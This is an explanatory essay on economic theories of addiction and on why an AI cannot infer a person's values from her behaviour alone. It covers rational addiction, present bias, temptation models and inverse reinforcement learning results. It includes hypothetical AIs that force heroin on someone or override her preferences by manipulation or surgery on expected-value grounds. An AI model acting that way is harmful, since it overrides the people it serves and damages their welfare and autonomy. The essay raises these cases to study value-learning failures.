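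Critics objected that the model implies addicts are happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy answered that people often turn to a drug because something like a divorce has already made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from using it. That last claim matters for an AI trying to help an addict. Becker and Murphy derived it from the assumption that people choose the best plan open to them, which means that taking away an option can't make them better off, and not from studying addicts who had lost access to their drug.

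The model also does not distinguish "wanting" from liking. If repeated drinking has sensitized someone, so that the corner shop triggers stronger "wanting" than it used to, an economist using this model would record a rise in the value of her next drink.

### Does a future price rise cut use today?

Becker and Murphy proposed a way to tell the addict in their model, who plans ahead, from a short-sighted one. The addict who plans ahead should cut down as soon as she learns that the drug's price will rise, because using it now would leave her more attached to it when it becomes expensive.

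In a simple example, a smoker thinks only about this week and next. A pack costs $2 each week, and smoking this week is worth $5 to her. If she smokes this week, she will have a cough next week that is as bad for her as losing $5, whether or not she smokes then, and a pack will again be worth $5. If she abstains this week, she will have no cough, and a pack next week will be worth only $1, so she won't buy it. Smoking in both weeks gives her $5 − $2 = $3 this week and $5 − $2 − $5 = −$2 next week. The total is $1, which is more than the $0 she gets from abstaining.

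Now she hears that a pack will cost $4 next week. Smoking in both weeks would total 3 − 4 = −1, and smoking only this week would total 3 − 5 = −2. She does best to stop today, even though today's price hasn't changed. A smoker who never looked ahead would count only this week's 3 and keep smoking.

In 1994 Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman looked for this effect in cigarette sales across American states from 1955 to 1985. They found that sales were lower when the next year's prices were higher, and later studies of cigarettes and other substances mostly agreed. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

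Becker and Murphy also point to the response to health news, citing an estimate that 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 per cent. Since the harms were mostly decades away, many smokers must have given the future some weight. The fall is weaker evidence about those who kept smoking, because they may have been more short-sighted, as Becker and Murphy accept.

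Gruber and Köszegi (2001) argued in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* that the price evidence was much weaker than it looked. Between 1973 and 1996, states passed only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes a year or more before they took effect, so smokers could hardly have anticipated them. Slow trends could also produce the result. If smoking falls fastest in the states where taxes are gradually rising, higher taxes next year will go with less smoking this year even if nobody looks ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend, the relationship reversed.

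Sales are also a poor measure of smoking, because people stock up. In November 1988 California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then dropped to around 6. Someone who saw only the sales figures might conclude that the announcement had made Californians want cigarettes more.

Gruber and Köszegi therefore compared smoking before and after states announced tax rises that had not yet taken effect. They used birth records, which since 1989 had included how much the mother smoked and covered about 4 million births a year. When a state announced a tax that would raise the price by 10 per cent, smoking fell by 1.5 to 1.8 per cent before the tax took effect. Shops do not seem to have raised prices early. In Alaska, for example, cigarettes went up by 4 cents in the quarter before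 a 70-cent tax took effect and by 88 cents in the quarter when it did. The early fall in smoking is good evidence that some smokers look ahead, though women who have just given birth are not typical smokers, and some may have become less willing to admit to smoking.

### The milk problem

A test for rational addiction should also give a negative result for things that aren't addictive. The usual version predicts this year's consumption from last year's consumption, this year's price and next year's consumption:

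c(t) = a₀ + a₁·c(t−1) + a₂·p(t) + a₃·c(t+1)

Economists take a positive a₃ as a sign of foresight. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied this test to Canadian data and found that milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be rationally addictive, with milk appearing more addictive than cigarettes.

Suppose, for example, that nobody plans their milk drinking and it drifts slowly, so that each year's departure from the average is 0.9 times the previous year's plus some random change. The best linear prediction of one year's figure from the years on either side still gives each neighbour a weight of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5, because in a slow drift the middle year tends to be close to both. Economists try to avoid this problem by using prices to stand in for next year's consumption. But in Auld and Grootendorst's simulations, false positives were still likely if consumption changed slowly, or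 if even a small part of the variation in price was a response to demand.

In *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2020) attribute the paradox to the equation. The best plan satisfies it, but so do other paths, including some on which consumption grows without limit. They derived an equation for the best plan itself, which contains next year's price instead of next year's consumption. When they applied it to the same Canadian data, only cigarettes met the test for rational addiction.

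The new test is better, but milk came close to passing it. The estimated effect of next year's milk price was about 1.7 times its standard error, just under the usual cut-off of about 2, while the figure for cigarettes was over 9. Unlike with cigarettes, a higher milk price next year went with more milk this year. Under Dragone and Raggi's rule, that also counts as foresight, since people may stock up before a price rise, but few people can be storing milk for a year. The data are also only a few decades of national totals. So the case that smokers look ahead rests more on the announced taxes than on this comparison with groceries.

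### Looking ahead without keeping to a plan

Someone can look ahead and still fail to do what she planned. Gruber and Köszegi showed this by changing one assumption in Becker and Murphy's model. Their smoker weighs her options by

u(now) + b·[γ·u(next period) + γ²·u(the period after) + …]

In this formula, γ is an ordinary discount for delay, and b, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now. If b is 1, the smoker is Becker and Murphy's consistent planner. If b is less than 1, she may sincerely prefer to stop next month and then, when next month comes, prefer to put it off again. Economists call this present bias. Gruber and Köszegi call a present-biased smoker sophisticated if she knows this about herself and naive if she doesn't.

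The two-week example shows why the price test can't detect present bias. If the cough costs $7 and b is 0.7, with γ at 1 and the other figures unchanged, smoking in both weeks gives a present-biased smoker 3 this week and −4 next week. She counts the −4 as only −2.8, so smoking seems worth 0.2 and she smokes. If she hears that next week's price will be $4, the −4 becomes −6, which she counts as −4.2, and she stops today. Her purchases match the consistent smoker's both with and without the news. Yet at the original price, if both weeks count in full, smoking leaves the consistent smoker better off by 1 and the present-biased smoker worse off by 1.

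A tax of 25 cents a pack would make the present-biased smoker stop, for a gain of 1. The consistent smoker would keep smoking and be 50 cents poorer. A government that could see only their purchases would not know which of them it was taxing.

Gruber and Köszegi calculated what this means for cigarette taxes. If Becker and Murphy are right, the tax should cover only the harm that smokers do to other people, which one US government estimate put at 33 cents a pack. Gruber and Köszegi put the harm to smokers themselves at $30.45 a pack, by valuing a year of life at about $99,000 and assuming that smokers die 6.1 years early. They set b at 0.9 over a month, so the smoker ignores a tenth of this harm, or about $3.05 a pack.

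The best tax is lower than $3.05 because a sophisticated smoker already smokes a little less to restrain her future self. The difference depends on how fast the stock fades and how strongly it affects present smoking. If 60 per cent of the stock fades each month and each extra unit raises present smoking by 0.7 units, the best tax is $1.70. Across the cases they tried, it ranged from $0.33 to $2.89. They ruled out the lowest figure because real smokers adjust to price changes too quickly to fit it, and concluded that the tax should be at least about a dollar higher than Becker and Murphy's model implies. The average American tax at the time was 65 cents.

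These figures depend heavily on b, which they took from laboratory studies of impatience rather than from smokers' purchases. In principle, they could have estimated b from how smokers respond to price rises at different distances in the future, but their data were too imprecise. They say they haven't proved that smokers are present-biased. They argue for it partly because smokers are bad at predicting their own behaviour. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they wouldn't be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had stopped by then. Naive present bias would explain the gap, but so would ordinary over-optimism about how hard it is to quit.

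They also had to decide whose preferences count. They judged the smoker's welfare by her long-run preferences, in which b plays no part. One could object that the self who wants a cigarette now has as good a claim as the others. But they also show that a small tax makes the smoker better off by the standards of every one of her selves, since each loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less and gains from the restraint of the later ones. That result doesn't require anyone to take sides between the selves. It does require b to be less than 1, which her purchases don't show. (Surveys of how happy smokers are after a tax rise offer a different kind of evidence.)

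### A struggle within one person

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided the person more explicitly. Their 1981 theory of self-control describes a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom exists for one moment and cares only about that moment. The planner tries to control the doers much as the owner of a firm tries to control its managers. She can change what a doer finds attractive, for example through guilt, or restrict what the doer is able to do. Her control is never complete, because guilt spoils some of the pleasure and rules are clumsy. When a drinker buys a bottle, the doer gets what it wants and the planner has decided that preventing the purchase is not worth the drawbacks, so neither has misunderstood anything.

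Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's dual-self model of 2006 works in a similar way. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves who enjoy the same things but ignore the future. The long-run self can make a short-run self behave differently through self-control, but this causes strain, which grows with the pleasure given up. Suppose a drink brings 3 units of pleasure tonight and 4 units of harm later, and the strain of self-control equals half the pleasure given up. Resisting would leave the person 1.5 units worse off and drinking would leave her 1 unit worse off, so she drinks. If the strain were only a fifth of the pleasure given up, resisting would leave her 0.6 units worse off, so she would abstain. She would still gain 0.6 units if someone took the drink away, but an observer who saw her abstain every night would see no sign of a problem.

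Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, reached something similar without splitting the person in two. They assume that a person cares about what was on the menu as well as what she chose from it. Their example is someone who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger at noon. She would rather go to a restaurant that serves no hamburgers, even if she could manage to resist one. The value of a menu A is

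U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u(x) is how good option x would be if it were the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. Self-control reduces her utility by the difference in v between the most tempting option on the menu and the one she chose.

If someone ranks a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish first, one that serves both dishes second and one that serves only hamburgers last, Gul and Pesendorfer can infer that the hamburger tempts her and that she would resist it. They couldn't infer this from her lunches alone, because what she eats depends only on the sum u + v, much as the drinker's receipts determined only the sum of a reward and a cue's pull.

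The person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model has the same preferences in the morning and at noon, and she has no conflicting selves. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) reports that in finite settings the model can reproduce any behaviour that present-bias models produce, but with different implications for welfare. In a model with conflicting selves, removing an option is a clear improvement only if every self gains. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, removing a temptation that the person would rather not face is always an improvement. Yet she makes no error when she gives in, because eating the hamburger is the best she can do given the menu.

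### A mistake set off by a cue

Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, thought that all of these theories overlooked that addicts often call their drug use a mistake, some even while they are using. In the rival theories, a person chooses what is best by her own standards at that moment. She may regret the choice later, but she can't truthfully say that another choice would have been better by her standards both then and now. A naive present-biased smoker does make an error, but about what she will do next month.

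In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a person is always in either a "cold" or a "hot" mode. In the cold mode, she considers all her options and their consequences, including the chance that using now will cause trouble later. In the hot mode, she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. Cues trigger the hot mode, and the more she has used in the past, the more likely it becomes. She knows this and plans for it when she is cold, perhaps by taking a different route home. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) state as a premise that addicts' use is "frequently a mistake".

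The two versions give somewhat different reasons for the mistake. In the 2002 version, it happens mainly because a cue fixes the person's attention on the drug and the high, and she doesn't consider the alternatives. In the published article, according to the outline *Bernheim and Rangel (2004) on Cues and Addiction* (2015), addictive drugs interfere with how the brain forecasts near-term pleasure. Both versions draw on the research that separates "wanting" from liking.

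Some of Bernheim and Rangel's evidence comes from experiments in which the psychologist Walter Mischel offered children a small treat now or a better one if they waited. Children waited longer when the small treat was covered. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that attention can change a choice without changing what the child prefers. That is a reasonable reading, but children may also just find a treat more tempting when they can see it, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Bernheim and Rangel also cite a survey from 2000 in which 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day while trying to quit, but only 4.7 per cent had stopped for more than three months. These figures fit present bias about as well as they fit a theory of cue-triggered mistakes.

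If Bernheim and Rangel are right, a high tax may be the wrong remedy even when people use far too much of a drug. Someone in the hot mode buys the drug at any price, so a tax makes her poorer without stopping her. Bernheim and Rangel find that in some circumstances the best policy is to subsidise the drug, and that banning it may then be better than taxing it. Gruber and Köszegi also think that people smoke too much, but in their model a tax always helps a present-biased smoker because she responds to the price whenever she decides whether to smoke.

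A switch between two modes is a simplification, since even people with severe addictions sometimes resist a cue. The harder problem for an observer is that a record of purchases doesn't show whether the buyer was in the hot or cold mode. Bernheim and Rangel assume that addicts' drug use is "frequently" a mistake, with support from what addicts report, but nobody could infer this from purchases alone.

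### One drinker, three explanations

Suppose a woman drinks every time she goes to a certain bar and never drinks anywhere else. At least three of these accounts fit her behavior exactly.

On Becker and Murphy's account, she drinks because a drink at the bar has a net value of 1 to her, while abstaining has a value of 0. Drinking at home, without the company, has a negative net value.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a drink has a value (u) of −2 and a temptation (v) of 3, while abstaining scores 0 on both. She drinks because u + v is 1 for drinking and 0 for abstaining. The value of her evening is this sum minus the highest temptation on the menu, which is 1 − 3 = −2. Resisting would have given 0 − 3 = −3, so giving in was the better choice. Elsewhere the temptation is below 2, and she resists it.

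On Bernheim and Rangel's account, seeing the bar puts her in the hot mode and she drinks, even though drinking has a value of −2. She doesn't encounter the cue elsewhere.

Now suppose that the bar stops serving alcohol:

| Why she drinks | Value of her evening with alcohol on sale | Value without it | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is part of a consistent plan | 1 | 0 | she loses 1 |
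| She gives in to temptation | −2 | 0 | she gains 2 |
| A cue triggers a mistake | −2 | 0 | she gains 2 |

An AI that had watched the woman at the bar for years could predict every drink correctly and still not know whether removing the alcohol would help or harm her. Mathematicians have proved more general results of this kind. Economists often estimate people's preferences from their behaviour so that they can judge changes nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to show that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off. An economist who used the same method on the woman would misjudge her welfare if he had picked the wrong explanation for her drinking.

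Her decision to go to the bar doesn't show whether she drinks as part of a plan, from temptation or by mistake, either. If seeing her friends there is worth 5 to her, the whole evening is worth 6 in the first case and 3 in the other two, so she goes in all three.

The gain of 2 in the temptation case also depends on the assumption in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula that temptation disappears once the drink is off the menu. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that cravings work this way, and point out that many addicts enter a clinic expecting to crave the drug while they are there. If the woman's urge stayed as strong after the bar stopped serving, her evening would be worth 0 − 3 = −3, compared with −2 when she could drink. She would then lose 1 from the change, the same as if she had been drinking to a plan.

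Other changes could distinguish the accounts. Suppose the bar still sold alcohol but hid everything that reminded her of drinking. She would stop if a cue had been triggering a mistake. She would keep drinking if it was part of a plan, or if she was giving in to temptation as Gul and Pesendorfer describe it, because their formula depends on what is available, not on what she can see. Now suppose her friends offered to meet at a café with no alcohol. If she enjoys their company equally in both places and chooses with a clear head, she should prefer the bar if she drinks according to a plan, and the café if she drinks by mistake or gives in to a temptation that goes away when alcohol is unavailable.

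## What can be proved about inferring values from behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a longer record of behaviour, covering more places and more kinds of choice, would not rule out all but one account of the woman at the bar, or of anyone else, at least for an observer who assumes nothing about how people get from what they value to what they do. Other results are more encouraging, but all of them depend on assumptions about how values lead to actions.

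### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. Her planner, p, is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, so it includes her foresight and skill as well as her biases and lapses. Her policy, π, lists what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if

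p(R) = π

The set-up makes the observer's task easier by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy. It can predict what she would do in any situation, including those that never arise, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. It only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

The first theorem is that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

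That planner may look like a cheat, but there are plenty of others. Take the drinker who buys wine at six o'clock and regrets it at breakfast. Each of these pairs predicts every purchase she makes:

| Her planner | Her reward function | What an AI that believed this would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | help her buy wine |
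| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | stop her buying wine, and stop her doing everything else she does |
| Follows a fixed script and ignores rewards | 0 for everything | nothing in particular |
| Mostly does what she values but gives in near the shop | negative for drinking, positive for much of the rest of her life | help her avoid the shop at six |

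Most people would choose the last row. But that pair has a mirror image, which reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse them back before acting. In the mirror image, drinking wine at six is good for her and nearly everything else she pursues is bad for her, so she spends most of her time working against her own interests. Nothing she could do would favour the sensible account over this one, because both predict exactly the same behaviour.

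IRL researchers already knew of milder kinds of ambiguity. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is better, so that ambiguity doesn't need to be resolved. If an observer knows that a person always chooses what is best for her, it can narrow down her rewards by watching her in different environments. With an unknown planner, more environments may not help, because all the pairs in the table already cover every situation she could be in.

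Suppose an AI must either bring the drinker wine or take it away, and that the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. A wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one would. The AI can limit the expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function that the person's behaviour can't rule out and for which the AI's loss is at least half the largest possible. This is the worst case, so the actual loss may be smaller. An AI with good reason to think some reward functions likelier than others would do better on average, but that reason would have to come from something other than the person's behaviour.

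### Why the simplest pair need not be the sensible one

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule favours the silly pairs in the table instead of ruling them out.

They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for a pair into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the silly pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. The one in the top row needs only a program for the policy, plus an instruction to give a reward of 1 for doing what that program does and to pick the action with the highest reward.

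Suppose that the shortest program for the drinker's policy is a million bits long and that this instruction takes 50 more. A standard way to turn simplicity into odds is to halve the probability for every extra bit. If the sensible pair took 1,000,150 bits, 100 more than the silly one, the observer would think it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times less likely. Reversing the signs to get the mirror image takes only a few bits, so simplicity hardly distinguishes the mirror image from the sensible pair, and which of the two is shorter may depend on the programming language.

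Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly pairs are close to the minimum length if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, mainly because it must contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to get such differences right. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. So some of the information in a sensible pair seems to come from whoever is judging the behaviour, not from the behaviour itself.

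Critics have replied that a pair can be very complex and still be the simplest one available. The drinker's behaviour comes from a brain, and perhaps the shortest program that produces that behaviour would simulate something like values, urges and habits. The sensible pair might then be the shortest, and the silly pairs, which have to include a program for her behaviour, would be slightly longer. They add that the same reasoning would count against physics, because someone could "explain" the history of the universe by a law that lists everything that happens, yet simplicity serves physicists well.

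The first of these replies seems right as far as it goes, since nobody has shown that the sensible pair is longer. The comparison with physics is less convincing, because physicists mostly use simplicity to predict things, and this observer can already predict everything. Even if the shortest program did simulate the drinker's brain, someone would still have to decide which parts of the simulation were her values. Her "wanting" outside the shop could go into the reward function, as something she cares about, or into the planner, as something that gets in her way, and the program would run the same either way.

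Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. The silly pairs still count as simple when a program's running time is measured as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each silly pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude the silly pairs in the table but allow other contrived ones.

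### Added assumptions and evidence from inside

People routinely judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation or a preference for simple explanations. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable way to decide. For the drinker, one such assumption might be that what she arranges when calm is better evidence of her values than what she buys outside the shop. That would exclude the mirror image, and most people would accept it in her case. But it also assumes part of what the AI was meant to infer. An economist who thought her drinking was part of a consistent plan could fairly ask why her calm moments should count for more.

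Asking her what she values doesn't avoid the problem, because her policy includes what she says. If she is fully rational, as in the top row of the table, then "I want to stop" was just the most useful thing to say with her sister in the room. An observer who takes the remark as evidence of her values has to make an assumption about her planner, namely that she usually means what she says about her values. That is a good assumption about most people.

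An observer might also look at how a decision comes about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only a very unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be interested in Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win big, because his manner suggests that he will probably win. These motives are opposites in this hand, but both would lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to check whether her estimate came from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

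That works only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no labels. Experiments on "wanting" and liking are the closest substitute for such labels in people. They may show that a cue triggered an urge, which would be a reason to treat the urge as part of the planner, but someone still has to accept that reason.

### The heroin model

Armstrong's earlier blog post *Heroin model* describes an AI that treats people worse as it learns more about them. The AI can either force heroin on someone or leave her alone. If it forces heroin on her, she will desperately seek out more. If it doesn't, she will mildly avoid the drug.

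The AI is unsure what she prefers. If she strongly prefers to avoid heroin, forcing it on her is worth −2 and leaving her alone is worth 2. If she mildly prefers to avoid it, the values are −1 and 1. If she loves heroin, they are 2 and −2. The AI also considers conditional preferences, such as strongly preferring heroin if the AI has forced it on her and mildly preferring to avoid it otherwise.

At first the AI knows little about how people behave, but it has a vague idea that they think heroin is bad. It gives a probability of 0.45 to the strong dislike, 0.45 to the mild one and 0.1 to everything else. Even if that last 0.1 all went to loving heroin, the expected values would be

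forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

leaving alone: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

The true figures are below −1.15 and above 1.15, because some of the other possibilities are less favourable to heroin. The AI leaves her alone.

Then the AI learns exactly how people behave with and without the drug. It still assumes that they are rational, and only the conditional preference on its list would make a rational person seek heroin desperately after a forced dose and mildly avoid it otherwise. The AI therefore forces heroin on her, because satisfying the strong preference this creates is worth 2, while leaving her alone and satisfying her mild preference to avoid heroin is worth only 1.

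The AI now predicts her behaviour perfectly but has made a terrible decision. Armstrong blames the AI's assumption that people are rational. If a forced dose makes anyone seek heroin, whatever they prefer, then her seeking it is not evidence of what she prefers, and the AI should have kept its original estimate of her preferences. But the AI can't learn this by watching people, because it can explain any behaviour as rational by supposing complicated enough preferences.

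Commenters on the post found a gap in the argument. What a person does after a forced dose shows only how she ranks the options she has then. If every outcome after the dose were worth 1,000 less to her, she would make the same choices, but the AI would no longer give her the dose. The figures of 2 and 1 therefore don't follow from her behaviour, even if she is rational. Armstrong agreed that an AI would need some rule for putting the two situations on one scale. He had taken her desperate search for heroin as evidence of how rewarding it was. A commenter asked why it wasn't evidence of how bad it was to go without, and Armstrong conceded the point.

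Another commenter imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal. Suppose a woman who has never taken it has a wellbeing of 0. After one dose, her wellbeing is −10 whenever she goes without the drug and 0 when she takes it. She will be right to seek it desperately, even though the first dose only harmed her. An AI that took her desperation as a measure of reward would have reason to give her that first dose. The AI goes wrong even though it is correct to assume she is rational, so a better account of human error would not be enough to fix it. The example is close to the theory that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape feeling bad.

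One objection was that the heroin model would look harmless if it were about socks. Someone given a single sock may go looking for another, which she wouldn't otherwise have done, but no one would call the gift an assault. This seems a fair point about the mathematics, because the pattern of behaviour is the same in both cases. Readers find the heroin case horrifying because of what they already know about heroin.

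The most useful suggestion in the comments was to check whether the person tries to bring the change about or prevent it. In the model she has no say in whether she gets the first dose, but real people do, and most of them turn heroin down. A rational person who went out of her way to avoid a first dose would show that she ranked life after it below life without it. An observer could still ask whether she knew what she was avoiding, but it would at least have seen her choose between the two.

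Armstrong and Mindermann later pointed out that an AI might override someone's preferences even if it thought she was very unlikely to benefit. They use "override" to mean changing what a person pursues, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. Suppose an AI assigns a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that whatever she pursues afterwards will really be good for her. Leaving her alone is worth 10 whether or not the hypothesis is true. Overriding her is worth 100 if it is true, since the AI can pick a pursuit that is very easy to satisfy, and 6 if it is false. The AI therefore overrides her, because the expected value of doing so is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7. These invented numbers show why it isn't enough for an AI to consider the right answer likely. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues found further problems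 of this kind with agents that learn a reward function while acting on it.

### When the observer knows the bias

Skalse and Abate (2025) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a record of a person's choices may not be enough for an observer to work out what would be best for her, even if the observer knows the exact formula for how those choices depart from her interests.

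They study people who discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a reward t steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + kt). If k is 1, a reward now counts in full, one at the next step counts half and one at the step after that counts a third. Their example is a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1 to her, exercising is worth −16, the later benefits of exercise are worth 30, and going home is worth 0. Before she joins, the whole plan looks worthwhile:

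−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she is at the gym, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are only one step away:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

So she would rather go home. Any non-exponential discounting can produce such reversals. A naive woman joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated one doesn't join because she knows she would go home. Skalse and Abate also consider a resolute woman, who joins and exercises because she sticks to her first plan.

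Now consider two naive women, both with k equal to 1. One has the rewards just given. The other enjoys signing up for things, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it:

| | Would benefit from exercise | Likes signing up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefits | 30 | 0 |
| How much better joining looks than going home, at the start | 1 | 1 |
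| How much better exercising looks than going home, at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, with nothing discounted | 13 | 0 |
| Joining and going home, with nothing discounted | −1 | 1 |

Both women join the gym and go home without exercising. Joining appeals exactly as much to one as to the other, and so does exercising, so they will even make random errors at the same rate. An observer who knew their bias perfectly and watched them for a lifetime couldn't tell them apart. Yet one would be much better off if somebody made her exercise, while the other is already doing what suits her.

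Skalse and Abate show that cases like this are normal. Their theorem covers almost any environment that eventually ends and in which a person's actions affect what she faces next. For every reward function she might have, there is another that would make her behave identically but has a different best course of action under exponential discounting. The only exception is when exponential discounting gives the next step the same weight relative to the present as she does. The theorem applies whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated.

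This means IRL can't work out from such a record what the person would do without her bias, which is what an AI trying to help her would want to know. But for naive and sophisticated people, the record does show how much better one action looks to them than another at each point, so the observer can still predict what they will do in the same circumstances.

The theorem also concerns one environment at a time, and if the bias is known, a new environment can help. Suppose the gym began to offer a contract that forced members to exercise. The woman who would benefit values the contract and an ordinary membership equally, at 1, because she expects to exercise anyway. The woman who likes signing up values the contract at 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 and the ordinary membership at 1, so she would choose the contract less often. Rawat and Rust describe a more general proof from 2022 that if an observer has data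 from environments that differ enough, the reward function it infers will carry over to new environments, even if it hasn't fully identified that function. But a result of this kind requires a behavioural model. Without one, an observer could watch the drinker in every environment and still be unable to rule out any of the pairs in the table.

### When mistakes are informative

An observer with the right model of someone's mistakes may learn more from those mistakes than from good decisions. In one of Evans and colleagues' simulations, someone sets off for a vegetarian café but ends up in a donut shop on the way. Their program inferred that the walker either makes large random errors or is naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set off for it, but not much more, because she gave in when she reached the donut shop. Another walker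 takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. She may expect to be tempted, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

The program could draw these conclusions because Evans and colleagues had specified which mistakes a walker could make. She could have false beliefs, make random errors, and discount hyperbolically in a naive or sophisticated way. Their assumptions ruled out her walking to the donut shop out of habit, or because the sign set off an urge unrelated to how good donuts are.

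To check the results, Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same walks. When someone ate donuts twice and went to the café once, 54 per cent of 50 people thought she preferred the café, close to the program's probability of 0.59. But the margin of error was 7 points, so 54 per cent is hard to distinguish from an even split. Agreement with human judges is also limited evidence that an inference is correct, because the judges and the programmers may share the same normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

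Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided that difficulty by simulating the people as well, so that they knew the true reward functions. In one test, a driver merging into traffic had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much she cared about speed, so the observer gave the true reward function a probability of about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The observer did about as well with her as if it had given the true reward function a probability of 50 per cent.

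Even random errors can help an observer infer values. Someone who always takes the better of two options shows which one is better but not by how much. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the observer can estimate the difference from how often she slips, as it did when it inferred a larger reward from 29 purchases in 30 evenings than from 24.

All of this requires the right model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that a biased person made only random errors, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did better with an imperfect model of the bias, such as when it knew the type but not the strength, or assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. These results are encouraging, but they come only from simulated people with one bias each.

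This is harder to apply to addiction, because a mistake is informative only if it depends on what the person values. The short-sighted driver swerved because she cared about speed, but in Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, someone in the "hot" mode takes the drug regardless of her preferences. An observer who knew this could do no better than to disregard her choices in that mode and learn her values from her choices in the "cold" mode. The planner that ignores rewards may therefore be a fairly good account of her behaviour in the hot mode, though it is absurd as an account of a whole life.

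Changes in behaviour can also be informative. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine someone with two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana at random. If she already knows this, an observer can't tell from her choice of button which fruit she prefers. If she is still learning, she will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit she prefers and switch after getting the other. In a larger simulation with 25 possible reward functions, an observer that wrongly assumed fixed behaviour raised the probability of the true one only slightly above its initial 4 per cent.

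A drinker's early history might be revealing in the same way. But if drinking has sensitized her, she will also drink more and more often without having discovered anything good about it. An observer that attributed every change to learning would conclude that she had discovered how much she liked drinking.

### Models that are partly wrong

Every behavioural model of a real person will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. So it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error about the person. For the drinker whose receipts determine only a total of 1.39, a small error about the pull of the cue might reverse the conclusion about whether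 she should buy. She is better off buying by 0.19 if the pull is 1.2, but better off not buying by 0.21 if it is 1.6. An observer would need to know the pull quite precisely to advise her, whereas a rough estimate would do if it were 5.

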